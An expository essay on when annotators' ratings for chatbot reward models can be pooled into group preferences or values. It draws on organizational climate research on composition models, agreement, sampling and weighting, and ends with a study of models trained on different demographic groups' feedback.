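# When annotator ratings can be pooled into a group's values

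## How workplace surveys and reward models pool individual ratings

Companies that develop AI chatbots pay people, called annotators, raters or labelers, to judge the chatbots' answers, and use the judgments in training. Each judgment comes from one person, but training requires a single standard, so developers combine many people's judgments into one score. Researchers often call the result "human preferences" or "human values". Whether those names are accurate depends on facts about the annotators that the score does not include.

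Psychologists who study workplaces asked employees to describe their firm and averaged the answers to measure the firm's "climate". From the 1970s on, they argued about when such an average actually describes the firm. Their debate produced definitions and statistical checks that people pooling annotations can use, with some care.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method for turning annotators' judgments into chatbot behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives two replies an annotator might compare, both to a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user to run through the slides a few times, sleep, and stop overthinking. The other begins with sympathy, then suggests practicing once, choosing one or two main points, and resting. Neither reply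 is wrong. An annotator who picks the warm one may be expressing a taste, a view about how to treat anxious strangers, or a guess at what the employer wants, but the data contain only the choice.

Developers collect such choices in several formats. Some formats ask for a plain choice between two replies, and others offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce answers on the scale to a win or loss before training. Annotators can also score one reply at a time, say from 1 to 5, but according to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary information.

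*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives a simple outline of how developers use annotators' judgments. If several annotators judged the same output, the developer aggregates their judgments, for instance by majority rule. The developer then fits a reward model, which can score any output, and trains the language model against those scores. In practice, often only one annotator has judged an output, so there is nothing to aggregate before the reward model is fitted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established the standard recipe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to save money, assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. Pooling therefore happened mainly when OpenAI fitted a single reward model to all the contractors' comparisons.

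A reward model is usually a language model that developers have modified to output a single number. They train it until the replies that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The standard version takes the prompt and the reply as input, but no information about who judged them. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer the warm reply to the panicking user and three prefer the blunt one. The model can't give the two groups different scores, so it scores the warm reply somewhat higher for everybody. In the last stage, the language model being trained writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A user who would have preferred the blunt reply then tends to get the warm one too.

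Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they still pool annotators' judgments. Developers also now use AI systems for much of the judging, although Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### One employee's perception and the climate of a firm

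Organizational climate is the general picture of a workplace that employees form from its policies, routines, and what they see rewarded and expected there. Schneider, González-Romá and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Climate and Culture*, trace the idea to Kurt Lewin's group, which in 1939 used "social climate" for the atmosphere that leaders created among young campers. Later researchers studied climate almost entirely through employee surveys, and the early studies analyzed individuals even though the theory was about organizations.

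In 1974, Lawrence James and Allan Jones distinguished psychological climate, which is one person's perception of the workplace, from organizational climate, which is a property of a unit such as a team, department or firm. One machinist's answer to the survey item "Managers here act quickly when someone reports a hazard" is a piece of psychological climate. The statement that the plant has a strong safety climate is about the plant, and it could be false even if that machinist answered sincerely. James and Jones were wary of inferring organizational climate from psychological climate, and they recommended checking employees' perceptions against objective measures. Dov Zohar did something close to this in a 1980 study of safety climate, which, as Schneider and colleagues recount, found that employees' perceptions correlated with safety inspectors' rankings of the firms' safety practices.

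The mean can hide disagreement within a group. Suppose two teams of eight rate their leader on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone in the first team answers 3, while in the second, four people answer 1 and four answer 5. Both means are 3. Klein and Kozlowski (2000), in *From Micro to Meso*, use a similar split over a leader's charisma to make the point that the average may match no member's view. They also give the example of an orchestra whose members may all be skilled musicians and yet sound terrible together. Even if every individual score is accurate, the mean of the musicians' skill is a poor measure of the orchestra's, because the researcher has averaged the wrong thing.

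William Glick did not accept that a climate has to be shared. He argued in 1985 that every organization has a climate, high or low on various dimensions, however much its members disagree, and he treated disagreement as measurement error. James held that organizational climate consists in members attaching the same meaning to their surroundings, so without agreement the mean measures nothing. Chan (1998), in *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels*, treats these as two different composition models, or stated rules for how individual answers combine into a group property. Under Glick's definition, a researcher can defend the mean by showing that it predicts something, such as the firm's performance, while James's definition requires the researcher to show agreement as well. No statistic can settle which definition is right, because Glick and James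 used the same word for different things.

### Agreement and reliability

Checking whether people share a perception requires a measure of how alike their answers are, and answers can be alike in two quite different ways. Suppose two annotators score four replies from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 |
| X | 3 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 6 |
| Z | 5 | 7 |

The raters put the replies in exactly the same order, with the same gaps between them, and the correlation between their scores is a perfect 1. Yet they never once give the same score. Agreement concerns how close the scores are in absolute terms, and here it is poor. Reliability concerns how consistently the scores tell the replies apart, and here, if one ignores each rater's general level, it could not be better. (Some reliability statistics do penalize a difference in level, so it pays to ask which one an author has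 used.)

Milder versions of this appear in real ratings of AI output. In *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, two experts scored treatment plans that the chatbot wrote. They gave identical scores in 13 of 20 cases and their relative agreement was good, but one expert scored 0.40 points higher on average.

Whether the difference in level matters depends on how the ratings are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that a researcher using ratings of photographs can largely ignore the difference if they want only the highest- and lowest-ranked faces, but not if they select faces above a fixed score. Similarly, if a developer asks which of two replies is better, raters A and B give identical answers on all six possible pairs. If the developer instead counts replies rated 5 or higher as acceptable, rater A accepts one reply and rater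 B accepts three. Comparisons discard this difference, so a dataset of them can show perfect consensus between a lenient rater and a severe one, who might disagree sharply about what a chatbot should be allowed to write.

People can also agree closely within each workplace when their answers do not distinguish one workplace from another. James (1982), in *Organizational Climate*, constructed answers to a five-option question from 20 people in each of two workplaces. The answers cluster tightly within each workplace, with variances of 0.211 and 0.261, and the two means are almost the same, 3.00 and 3.05. An index of how far the workplace accounts for differences between answers is −0.047, which researchers read as zero. James asked why agreement inside one workplace should depend on its being different from another, and proposed measuring agreement separately for each group. Terminology was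 unsettled at the time, and James called both this agreement and the between-workplace index "interrater reliability". The field did not confirm until the 1990s that r_wg, the measure he helped to develop, is an index of agreement.

A reliability figure means little without knowing what the ratings are supposed to distinguish. In a workplace climate survey, employees normally describe only their own unit, so their answers need to distinguish between units. Annotators for a reward model each judge many replies, often of the same kinds that annotators elsewhere judge. If annotators in Brazil and Japan rank a hundred replies in the same order, their ratings distinguish the replies very well but do not distinguish the two countries at all. High reliability across replies is therefore good for a reward model, but it is not evidence that the model has captured anything particular to Brazil.

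### Three claims about one number

Anyone who pools ratings needs to know which claim about a group the pooled number supports and what evidence that claim requires. If 28 of 40 annotators, or 70 percent, prefer the warm reply for the panicking user, at least three claims might be drawn from that result, and they are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim is about the average of these raters, such as that 70 percent of these 40 people chose the warm reply. It requires an accurate record of their choices and a decision about how much weight each rater gets, and it holds even when raters disagree. A reward model still may not give this average. When most comparisons have a single judge, nobody knows how the other 39 would have chosen, so the model estimates their choices by generalizing from other prompts. Fitting also normally gives each comparison equal weight, so an annotator who judges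 ten times as many pairs has ten times the weight.

A claim about the average of a population, such as that about 70 percent of adults in some country would prefer the warm reply, needs a sample that represents that population. It doesn't need the raters to agree, just as an opinion poll can be accurate when the result is 51–49. With 40 people drawn at random, the margin of error around 70 percent is about 14 points either way, and collecting more comparisons from the same 40 people does not enlarge the sample. Contractors are also not a random sample. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that they aligned the model to these labelers' preferences, which the instructions and the setting of a paid job had influenced. To test how far the preferences carried over to other people, they fitted reward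 models to four-fifths of the labelers. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent for the labelers whose data they had used. That is decent evidence about other contractors hired in the same way, but little evidence about the public.

The most ambitious claim is that the group shares a value, for instance that people in this country believe you should respond to distress with sympathy. A flawless national sample that splits 70–30 supports a claim about the population's average, but it is evidence against the claim that the population shares the preference. An overall agreement rate is also weak evidence of a shared value, because different patterns of opinion can produce the same rate. Pairs of InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time. Two people picked at random would agree about that often if the group split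 84–16 on every comparison, or if it were unanimous on 45 percent of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. In the second case, more than half of the "preferences" in the data would not reflect a majority view.

Even strong agreement among annotators does not establish which group holds the value. Klein and Kozlowski expect a researcher who calls a property shared to explain how the members came to share it, and they list selection, socialization, leadership and contact between members among the usual explanations. Annotation projects have all of these. OpenAI chose its contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers, trained them, and answered their questions in a common chat room. Such processes produce a real climate that belongs to the firm where they occur. They may also produce a real consensus among annotators, but that consensus belongs to the project and not to the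 countries the annotators come from. Screening cannot fully explain the agreement at OpenAI, since a separate group of labelers who skipped the screening test agreed slightly more often, 77 percent of the time. But both groups came from the same vendors, so other things they had in common could still explain the agreement.

A developer may not need to claim that its annotators represent a wider group. Coyne notes that annotators sometimes only extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, and reads the InstructGPT project largely in this way. Such a project can legitimately select annotators for agreement. It becomes a problem if the developer then publicly describes the annotators as having spoken for the population or supplied independent evidence. Coyne calls this misattribution, and warns that it can make responsibility for harmful outputs appear to pass from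 the designers to the annotators, even though the designers have kept most of the control.

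## Deciding what kind of group property the ratings should yield

The same set of annotator ratings can yield a mean, a majority or a variance. Which of these describes the group depends on what the group property is supposed to be, so researchers need to make that decision before choosing a statistic. Researchers studying organizational climate often skipped this step. Chan complained in 1998 that studies seldom made their composition models explicit, and Wallace et al. (2016), in *Change the Referent*, still cited a review that had found the field had no standard way of measuring climate.

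Chan's remedy was a set of five composition models, which apply when every member's answer contributes to the group's score and no single member's answer determines it. He illustrated all five with the same imagined data, climate questionnaires from hundreds of people in many organizations, which shows that the data alone do not determine which model to use. Chan wrote about workplaces, so extending each model to annotators is an inference.

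### Five composition models

Under the additive model, a group's score is the sum or average of its members' scores, however much those scores vary. The researcher must show that the average is valid, meaning that it relates to other things as the theory predicts. In Chan's climate example, which uses Glick's definition, the average should predict the organization's performance. A similar claim about annotators would be that these raters give warm replies an average of 5.2 out of 7. Even if the raters disagreed widely, a developer could support this claim by showing that the average predicts how satisfied other users are with warm replies.

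The direct consensus model requires more. The group property has the same content as the individual one, except that the members share it. The researcher asks people about their own perceptions, calculates an index of agreement such as r_wg, and averages the answers only if the index meets a cutoff. The researcher must then show that the average is valid too. Chan's example is organizational climate as James defined it. The corresponding claim about annotators is that they share the belief that a chatbot should answer distress with sympathy, which requires nearly all of them to report that belief as their own.

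In the referent-shift consensus model, the researcher changes whom the question is about before checking agreement. Employees no longer report how they see the climate. They report how they think their colleagues see it, and if they agree, the average describes what Chan calls organizational collective climate. These can come apart, since an employee may like the place and believe that everyone else hates it. Chan gives a second example from research on teams. "I am confident that I can perform this task" and "I am confident that my team can perform this task" are questions about different things, and averaging answers to the question about oneself is often the wrong way to measure confidence in the team. For annotators, a shifted question would be whether most people in their country would find a reply offensive. Forty raters could all say yes without any of them being offended. Their agreement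 would support a claim about a common understanding of local standards, and would leave open what people privately feel. (Wording also affects how much raters agree.)

Researchers who use either consensus model hope for little variance and treat what remains as error. Those who use the dispersion model set out to measure the variance. Chan's example is climate strength, the degree to which employees see the climate alike. A researcher might expect greater climate strength to go with better performance. An equivalent claim about annotators would state how divided they are over how blunt a chatbot should be. Such a claim needs a theory of what the spread means, evidence that the index of spread predicts something, and a distribution without separate peaks.

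| Rating | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |

Both pools have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. Pool A shows what Chan calls low agreement, meaning that opinion is scattered and no position has a following. Pool B shows high disagreement, because it contains two camps with nobody between them. A single figure for pool B's spread is probably not a meaningful property of the pool, and Chan would have the researcher look for the subgroups instead. Pairwise comparisons hide the difference between the pools, because each comparison allows only two answers and a 50–50 split looks the same in either case. A developer has to follow individual annotators across many comparisons to see whether the same people consistently take the same side.

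The process model concerns how a group changes. The researcher describes a process in individuals, then identifies a group counterpart for each important part of it. Chan imagines an employee whose beliefs about helmets, inspections and reporting start out unconnected and gradually merge into one general belief about safety. In the organization, employees who at first disagree about safety gradually come to agree. Agreement between people is the counterpart of correlation between one person's beliefs. No formula produces the group property, and the researcher has to show that the theory holds at both levels. A developer would make this kind of claim if it said that its annotators came to share a standard of harmlessness over six months of discussion. It would need agreement scores from several points in time, because a high score at the end wouldn't show that the group had changed, and some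 account of how individual annotators' judgments became more coherent.

A study can use more than one of these models. If a researcher sets out to show consensus but finds it only in some groups, Chan suggests treating the level of agreement as a separate variable, or controlling for it while testing the original hypothesis. This is sensible for exploring data, but it can be abused. A developer might hope to find a shared value, get a 60–40 split, and then announce that it has captured a diversity of views, which is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

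### Whether disagreement is error

Glick and James disagreed about whether to run a test of agreement and, more fundamentally, about the unit of theory for climate. Glick (1985), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Organizational and Psychological Climate*, proposed using the organization as the unit for organizational climate and the individual only for psychological climate. James began from the individual in both cases, because he took one person's perception to be the basic unit of climate theory.

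On Glick's view, employees are a little like thermometers in a building. Their readings differ because of random error and various biases, but the building still has a temperature. Suppose each employee's rating of a firm is typically off by one point on a five-point scale, at random and independently of the others. The average of 25 ratings will then typically be off by only 0.2 points, and the average of 100 by 0.1, even though the individual ratings are as spread out as before. Averaging reduces only random error. If the whole workforce overrates the managers' honesty, surveying more employees will not correct the result.

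James refused to treat the differences as error. He argued that people with different needs, values and ideas of themselves will perceive the same workplace differently, and that researchers can measure those differences reliably, which they could not do if the differences were random error. One clerk may find an office with few rules ambiguous while another finds it pleasantly free, and each may keep that view for years.

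This suggests a rough test of which account fits a set of annotations. If an annotator who prefers the blunt reply to the panicking user also tends to prefer blunt replies to people who are grieving or angry, the preference is stable and belongs to the annotator. A developer may still have good reasons to outvote that person, but doing so overrides a preference rather than removing noise. If the annotator's disagreements with the majority show no pattern across batches of prompts, Glick's account is more plausible.

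James added that, before calculating agreement, a researcher should be reasonably sure that people were perceiving the same events. In data from technicians in 60 offices of a business machines company, he left out two aspects of climate, supervisor support and workgroup cooperation, because technicians in the same office could have different supervisors and workgroups. This condition matters a great deal for annotation because annotators may have judged different prompts. If one spent the week on cooking questions and another on suicide, a difference between their average scores could come entirely from the prompts.

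James's usage of the word "climate" has prevailed. Lynn and Ratcliff's review for the US Army, *Organizational Climate Annotated Bibliography* (2018), reports that most definitions of organizational climate include shared perceptions, and that researchers now generally accept organizational and psychological climate as different constructs. But this convention covers only one word, so it doesn't settle when other averages need agreement.

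### Reflective and formative properties

*Data Aggregation in Team Research* (Nijstad, Homan and colleagues, 2025) bases a more general rule on a distinction about the direction of causation, adapted from the theory of psychological measurement. A reflective group property is a shared condition that, according to the researcher's theory, causes the members' answers. If a team has a tense atmosphere, each member reports tension because of it, and apart from error the reports should match. A formative group property is a summary that the researcher constructs from the members' answers or characteristics. Age diversity is an example, since a team has it only because its members differ in age.

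Imagining the loss of one member helps to tell kinds of group property apart. When one of six people skips a survey about team atmosphere, the researcher loses some precision, but the other five can still report on the same atmosphere. If five members of a team are 30 years old and the sixth is 60, the oldest member's departure removes the age diversity itself, rather than making the estimate of it less precise.

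Nijstad and colleagues conclude that agreement is necessary "when and only when" the property is reflective. Members' answers to a question about a shared condition should be similar, so if they differ, either the measurement contains too much error or the condition is not really shared. Differing answers imply neither problem when the property is formative. Nijstad and colleagues examined 104 quantitative papers on teams, published in five leading journals between 2016 and 2020. In these papers, researchers had aggregated 301 variables from individuals to teams, of which 194 were reflective and 107 formative. Requiring agreement would therefore have been a mistake for more than a third of the variables. The classification is based on what the variables were supposed to represent, so it does not show that members actually agreed on the 194 reflective ones.

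The calculation rarely shows which kind a researcher had in mind. Researchers took a plain average for 191 of the 194 reflective variables and for 40 of the 67 formative variables whose definitions did not determine how to combine the scores. "The annotators' average preference" could likewise estimate a value the annotators share or summarize values that differ among them.

A developer who chooses a formative property doesn't need to show that annotators agree, but must justify how the ratings are summarized. Nijstad and colleagues note that when a team's result depends on its weakest member, the lowest score summarizes the team better than the average. The average can also be a poor summary of annotators' ratings. Suppose ten annotators rate the safety of a reply about medication from 1 to 5. Nine give it a 5, but the tenth, a pharmacist, gives it a 1 because the dose is dangerous. The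 mean of 4.6 badly overstates the reply's safety.

The same article also distinguishes three sources of agreement: members may have brought similar characteristics with them, encountered the same situation, or influenced one another. Nijstad and colleagues always treat a group's composition on a characteristic as formative if the group had no influence on that characteristic, even if a manager picked people for it. Chan was more permissive and allowed direct consensus for personality or ability if the researcher could say what the consensus meant.

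The stricter rule is awkward for annotation projects because annotators can agree without the pool having caused their agreement. A vendor that hires 40 people who already favor sympathetic replies will find excellent agreement, but it comes from whom the vendor chose to hire. Their answers might still reflect a property of another group. If growing up in a particular country taught all 40 people to meet distress with sympathy, their answers are evidence about that country's culture, but the developer would first have to rule out the hiring as the explanation.

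Glick's position does not fit neatly into this scheme. Glick treats organizational climate as something employees perceive with some error, which sounds reflective, yet Chan places this view under the additive model, which doesn't require agreement. Nijstad and colleagues would take low agreement as a sign of too much error. A defender of Glick could answer that only the error in the average matters, and that enough raters will make it small. The term "additive" covers both averages of preferences and averages of estimates, and the same annotators may supply both kinds of rating. Only estimates report on something outside the raters, which the raters can get wrong.

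### What the annotators are there to do

Whether an annotator is stating a preference or estimating something depends on the role the developer wants the annotator to play. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence, and exercising authority. The role affects how developers should choose annotators, what they should ask them, and whether it matters if the annotators agree.

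Annotators who extend the designers' judgment should answer as they think the designers would. Designers can overrule them freely and drop those who diverge too much. Agreement among annotators is a reasonable check, as is comparison with the designers' own answers.

Evidence is different because it can give the designers a reason to change their minds. Coyne separates evidence about facts, such as whether a medical dose is correct, from evidence about a community's beliefs or preferences, such as whether its members find a phrase offensive. When annotators judge facts, agreement is a useful sign because it suggests they are converging on something real. When they represent a community's preferences, Coyne advises against using agreement as a check at all. People in the community differ, so an accurate sample should differ too. The developer should also keep the percentages instead of reducing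 them to a majority verdict, because the division of opinion is part of what the annotators' ratings are meant to measure.

When annotators have authority, who they are gives the developer a reason to act on their ratings. Coyne compares such annotators to a small legislature. A lone contractor lacks this authority, but a randomly chosen or representative group might have it, provided the developer has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Legislatures vote because their members disagree, and a vote doesn't have to be nearly unanimous to be valid.

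Coyne finds all three roles in published work, although developers rarely name them. He reads the InstructGPT project mainly as extension. He thinks Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) treated crowdworkers as sources of evidence, because the team let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them for agreement. His example of authority is "jury learning" by Gordon and colleagues (2022), a method that models each annotator separately and has the practitioner decide which people determine the result, and in what proportions. These are interpretations, and some projects mix roles. OpenAI, for instance, told the InstructGPT labelers to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vague instructions partly explain why annotators often agree so little. If he is right, low agreement in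 existing datasets is hard to interpret, because two annotators who disagree may have different values, or one may be answering for the company and the other for the public.

Coyne also argues that the annotators' role should depend on the question. A company has a fair claim to decide its chatbot's tone, so extension suits matters of style. Judgments about dosages should serve as evidence about facts, and judgments about offensive song lyrics as evidence about community standards. He thinks people with authority should decide whether a chatbot takes a position on a political controversy. A developer who pools all these judgments in one dataset can't pick a single composition model for it, because the judgments are supposed to establish different things.

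### Connecting the roles to the composition models

Coyne does not discuss composition models, so the connections that follow are an inference, and some are looser than others.

Extension resembles referent-shift consensus. The annotator reports what somebody else would want, and annotators with good instructions should give similar answers. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient. Ten annotators who misread a rule in the same way will agree with each other and all be wrong about what the designers want, so the developer also needs a set of answers from the designers.

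Evidence about facts is closest to the additive model as Glick understood it, with annotators as fallible instruments. This model can require little agreement among annotators. Suppose each of five annotators has a 70 percent chance of correctly judging whether a claim is true, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree only 58 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses, yet the majority of the five will be right about 84 percent of the time. If the annotators are worse than chance, taking the majority makes the judgment less accurate. At 40 percent accuracy each, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time, although any two annotators still agree on 52 percent of claims. The developer most needs to know how accurate the annotators are and whether they make the same mistakes. Comparing some of their answers with known ones will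 show this better than measuring how often they agree.

Evidence about a community's preferences can take two forms, which call for different models. If the annotators are a sample of the community and report their own preferences, the model is additive and disagreement is harmless. Coyne also allows for annotators who are good at detecting what their community thinks. Like employees in a referent-shift survey, these annotators all estimate the same thing, such as the share of Kenyans who would find a joke offensive, so answers of 10 percent and 80 percent can't both be right. Coyne's advice against measuring agreement is right for annotators who report their own preferences, but it seems too sweeping for those who estimate their community's.

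Chan's framework covers only part of authority, although authority also looks additive, at least when the group decides by majority vote. A composition model specifies when a number describes a group, but a vote also has to be a legitimate way of making a decision. Its legitimacy depends on how the voters came to take part and whether the developer will respect the result, and correlation with an outside measure cannot establish it. Coyne adds that authority cannot be combined with extension. A developer that selects annotators for agreeing with its staff removes the independence that would have given their vote any weight.

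None of the three roles matches the process model. Dispersion is covered only indirectly, by Coyne's advice to keep the percentages when estimating community standards. How a developer might train on the disagreement itself is a separate problem.

### Does climate research ask for too much agreement?

Some climate researchers think that their field has overemphasized sharedness. In *Are the costs worth the benefits*, Kessler (2019) argues that relying on it hides some of what researchers want to understand. She describes four drawbacks, each of which comes from a possibly false assumption that researchers make when they aggregate.

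Researchers who aggregate individual perceptions assume that differences between individuals are random error, that everyone in the group is in the same social situation, that the group's boundaries are clear, and that its mean is meaningful. All four assumptions are doubtful for annotators. An annotator's lasting preference for blunt replies is not random error. One contractor may see violent material all day while another compares recipes. A Catholic nurse in Manila belongs to a nation, a church, a profession and an annotation project, but the dataset may record only the nation. If the pool is evenly divided, the mean may match nobody's view. Kessler would keep aggregation as an option, but she recommends weighing its benefits against these drawbacks and accepting that individual perceptions are sometimes more informative.

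In *Climate as a group level phenomenon*, a reply printed alongside her article, Luria (2019) defends measuring climate at the group level, arguing that groups influence which events people are exposed to, how they interpret them, and how their perceptions persist. He adds that several observers measure a climate more accurately than one, and compares aggregation to the wisdom of crowds. He grants that averaging loses information, but proposes recovering some of it by also measuring variability. He also questions whether the organization chart shows where groups begin and end, and suggests studying the informal groups that people form at work.

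A consensus theorist can also argue that two of the problems Kessler raises mainly affect researchers who aggregate without checking for agreement. Testing for agreement helps show whether a mean is meaningful, and a researcher who finds two camps can decide not to average their ratings. James also knew about the problem of boundaries. In 1982 he suggested that people in the same position, such as technicians, might be a better unit than the whole organization, and tentatively proposed the term "position climate". This reply is less convincing on individual differences. Even when a group passes the test, the researcher treats the remaining variation as error, and some of it may come from a small minority that consistently sees things differently.

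Luria's defense is also weaker for annotators than for employees because it depends on people living through the same events and making sense of them together. Many annotators work alone for an outside vendor and share little beyond the project. The wisdom of crowds is relevant when there is a right answer, as with a dosage, but it doesn't support the idea that averaging people's tastes brings anyone closer to a correct taste. Kessler's warning against assuming a shared value therefore applies more strongly to annotators than to employees, though it isn't an objection to a plain average that a developer presents as an average.

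The kind of evidence a developer needs therefore depends on the claim it intends to make:

| Intended claim | Composition model | Does it need agreement? | What else must the developer show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent of these raters prefer the warm reply | Additive | No | An accurate record and a stated weight for each rater |
| About 70 percent of adults in the country prefer it | Additive | No | A sample that represents the country's adults |
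| The dosage in this reply is correct | Additive, with raters as fallible observers | No fixed level, though agreement is a useful sign | Raters who do better than chance and don't share the same mistakes |
| People in the country share the value of answering distress with sympathy | Direct consensus | Yes | A representative sample, and reason to think the country, not the hiring, produced the agreement |
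| People in the country would generally find this reply offensive | Referent-shift consensus | Yes | Raters who know the community, checked against what its members report |
| The raters apply the company's standard | Referent-shift consensus | Yes | A match with the designers' own answers |
| The raters are divided over bluntness | Dispersion | No, the amount of agreement is the result | A theory of what the spread means, no separate camps, and evidence that the spread predicts something |
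| The raters developed a common standard over time | Process | Yes, and it must increase | Repeated measurements and an account of how individuals changed |
| The raters decided the matter on the public's behalf | Additive, as a vote | No | Random or representative selection, a fair voting rule, and a developer that accepts the result |

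## Recruiting raters and wording the question

Before collecting ratings, a developer has to decide whom to ask and what to ask them. Mistakes in either choice are hard to find later, because an agreement index measures only how much the recruited raters agreed on the question they saw.

### Who is in the pool

Suppose a country has two equal halves, and 95 percent of people in one half approve of a reply while 5 percent in the other do. Two people picked at random from the whole country will give the same answer half the time, but two picked from the same half will agree about 90 percent of the time. A developer who happens to recruit in only one half will find high agreement because the other half is missing. If that is the approving half, the ratings will look the same as they would if nearly everyone in the country approved.

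*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that researchers working on reward models commonly treat each annotator's label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, often without noticing. But recruitment is seldom random. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that many preference judgments come from very small pools of annotators, which sometimes include the developer's own staff. In one set of annotators it describes, 89.1 percent identified as male and the median age was 26.

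Some teams deliberately recruit more widely. The PRISM dataset includes people from underrepresented countries, recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset, describes PRISM as still heavily skewed toward Western countries, with too few people from each country to train a model for that country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, conducted through the polling company YouGov. Each national sample matched its country on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race. The paper reports that Community Alignment, the training dataset released with the survey, is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. This is much better than hiring whoever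 is available, but a sample can match a country on all of these traits and still contain too few religious people, or too few who dislike online surveys.

Researchers who aim for a balanced sample may not get one. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tried to recruit a balanced group of Americans and Germans through Prolific. Of their 1,095 participants, 44 percent were 30 or younger and only 4 percent were over 60. About 54 percent placed themselves on the liberal side and 19 percent on the conservative side. The team also removed about a quarter of its recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or answering in suspiciously uniform patterns. Such checks are sensible, but they change whom the sample represents if careless people differ in outlook from careful ones.

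The labels used for recruiting can be wrong too. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) recruited 104 people through Prolific according to whether they had personal experience of a topic, then asked them directly. For 97 of them, the answer matched the recruiting label. The other seven had been recruited as people without the experience but said they had it. Five of the seven were among the 12 people recruited as lacking the experience and assigned to questions about religion, where the recruiting filter was narrower than the later question. A developer who intends to report results by group should therefore ask raters directly which groups they belong to.

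### Correcting a skewed pool

If a developer knows how its pool differs from the population, it can give some raters more weight. Suppose 80 percent of the raters are young and 70 percent of those approve of a reply, while the other 20 percent are old and 40 percent of those approve. The pool's approval rate is

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 percent.

If the population is evenly split between young and old, the developer should replace the pool's shares with the population's:

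0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 percent.

In a population that was more than two-thirds old, the majority in favor would disappear.

With two groups, the error in the unweighted figure equals the error in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups' approval rates. Here the pool has 30 percentage points too many young people, and the young approve 30 points more often, so the error is 0.3 × 30 = 9 points. If the gap were 2 points, the same pool would be off by only 0.6 points. Representation therefore matters most on questions that divide the groups, and some questions may not divide them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten people judge each everyday scenario and found that their tendency to favor actions showing a given trait was similar across all the demographic groups recorded. The paper still recommends recruiting from more cultures and regions,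 since its result covers only those groups.

A developer may also need to correct for how many judgments each annotator made. Suppose one annotator makes 90 judgments and approves 80 percent of the time, while nine others make 10 judgments each and approve 50 percent of the time. Pooling the judgments gives 65 percent approval, but averaging each annotator's judgments first, then averaging across annotators, gives 53 percent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses this second method to check one of its measures, so that prolific annotators do not dominate. The two methods differed there by less than one point in every category, so the correction may not matter, but it takes very little work to try.

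Developers can also use the weights in training. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) does this by copying ratings from underrepresented annotators. In the example above, the developer would include each older rater's judgments four times so that the two age groups count equally. The researchers found that models for detecting offensive language did worse when trained on unrepresentative pools, and that copying improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates. The benefit was harder to assess for hate speech, which was rare in the data. They advise developers to learn from social science which characteristics affect how people annotate and whether they are willing to, collect those characteristics from annotators, and calculate weights from a census or a good survey.

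Copying a rating does not add a new opinion, so by a standard approximation, 100 raters weighted as in the example give an estimate only about as precise as 64 unweighted raters would. More precision is lost as the weights become more unequal. Ali and colleagues had 46 participants over 60. If that age group made up a quarter of the population, each of their ratings would have to count about six times, and the estimate of the whole group's views would depend on 46 people.

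Weighting also assumes that the people recruited from each group answer as the rest of that group would. Older people who do paid tasks online may be unusually comfortable with technology. Suppose 40 percent of them approve of the reply, but only 20 percent of older people in general do. The true figure for the evenly split population is then 45 percent, while the weighted estimate remains 55 percent. Nobody could detect this error from the ratings, even if the older raters all agreed, because the people who would have disagreed gave no ratings.

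Weighting by more characteristics can make it more believable that raters resemble the people they represent, since older people without a degree may resemble each other more than older people in general do. But two age groups, two genders, four levels of education and five regions already produce 80 combinations. A pool of 40 raters leaves at least half of them empty, and weighting can't make up for missing raters.

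### Does a different mix of raters produce a different model?

Ali and colleagues tested this directly. They showed participants replies to prompts about gender, drawn from the same set for everyone, and asked them to rate each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 percent higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants 44 percent higher than White participants. (These figures come from an ordinal regression, where such percentages normally refer to odds rather than to points on the rating scale.)

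The researchers then trained models on feedback from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated the comparison with seven base models. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on White raters' feedback had a similar advantage over those trained on Black raters' feedback. Models trained on women's feedback scored about 3 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Feedback on one quality affected only that quality. Women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not significantly change the models' emotional awareness.

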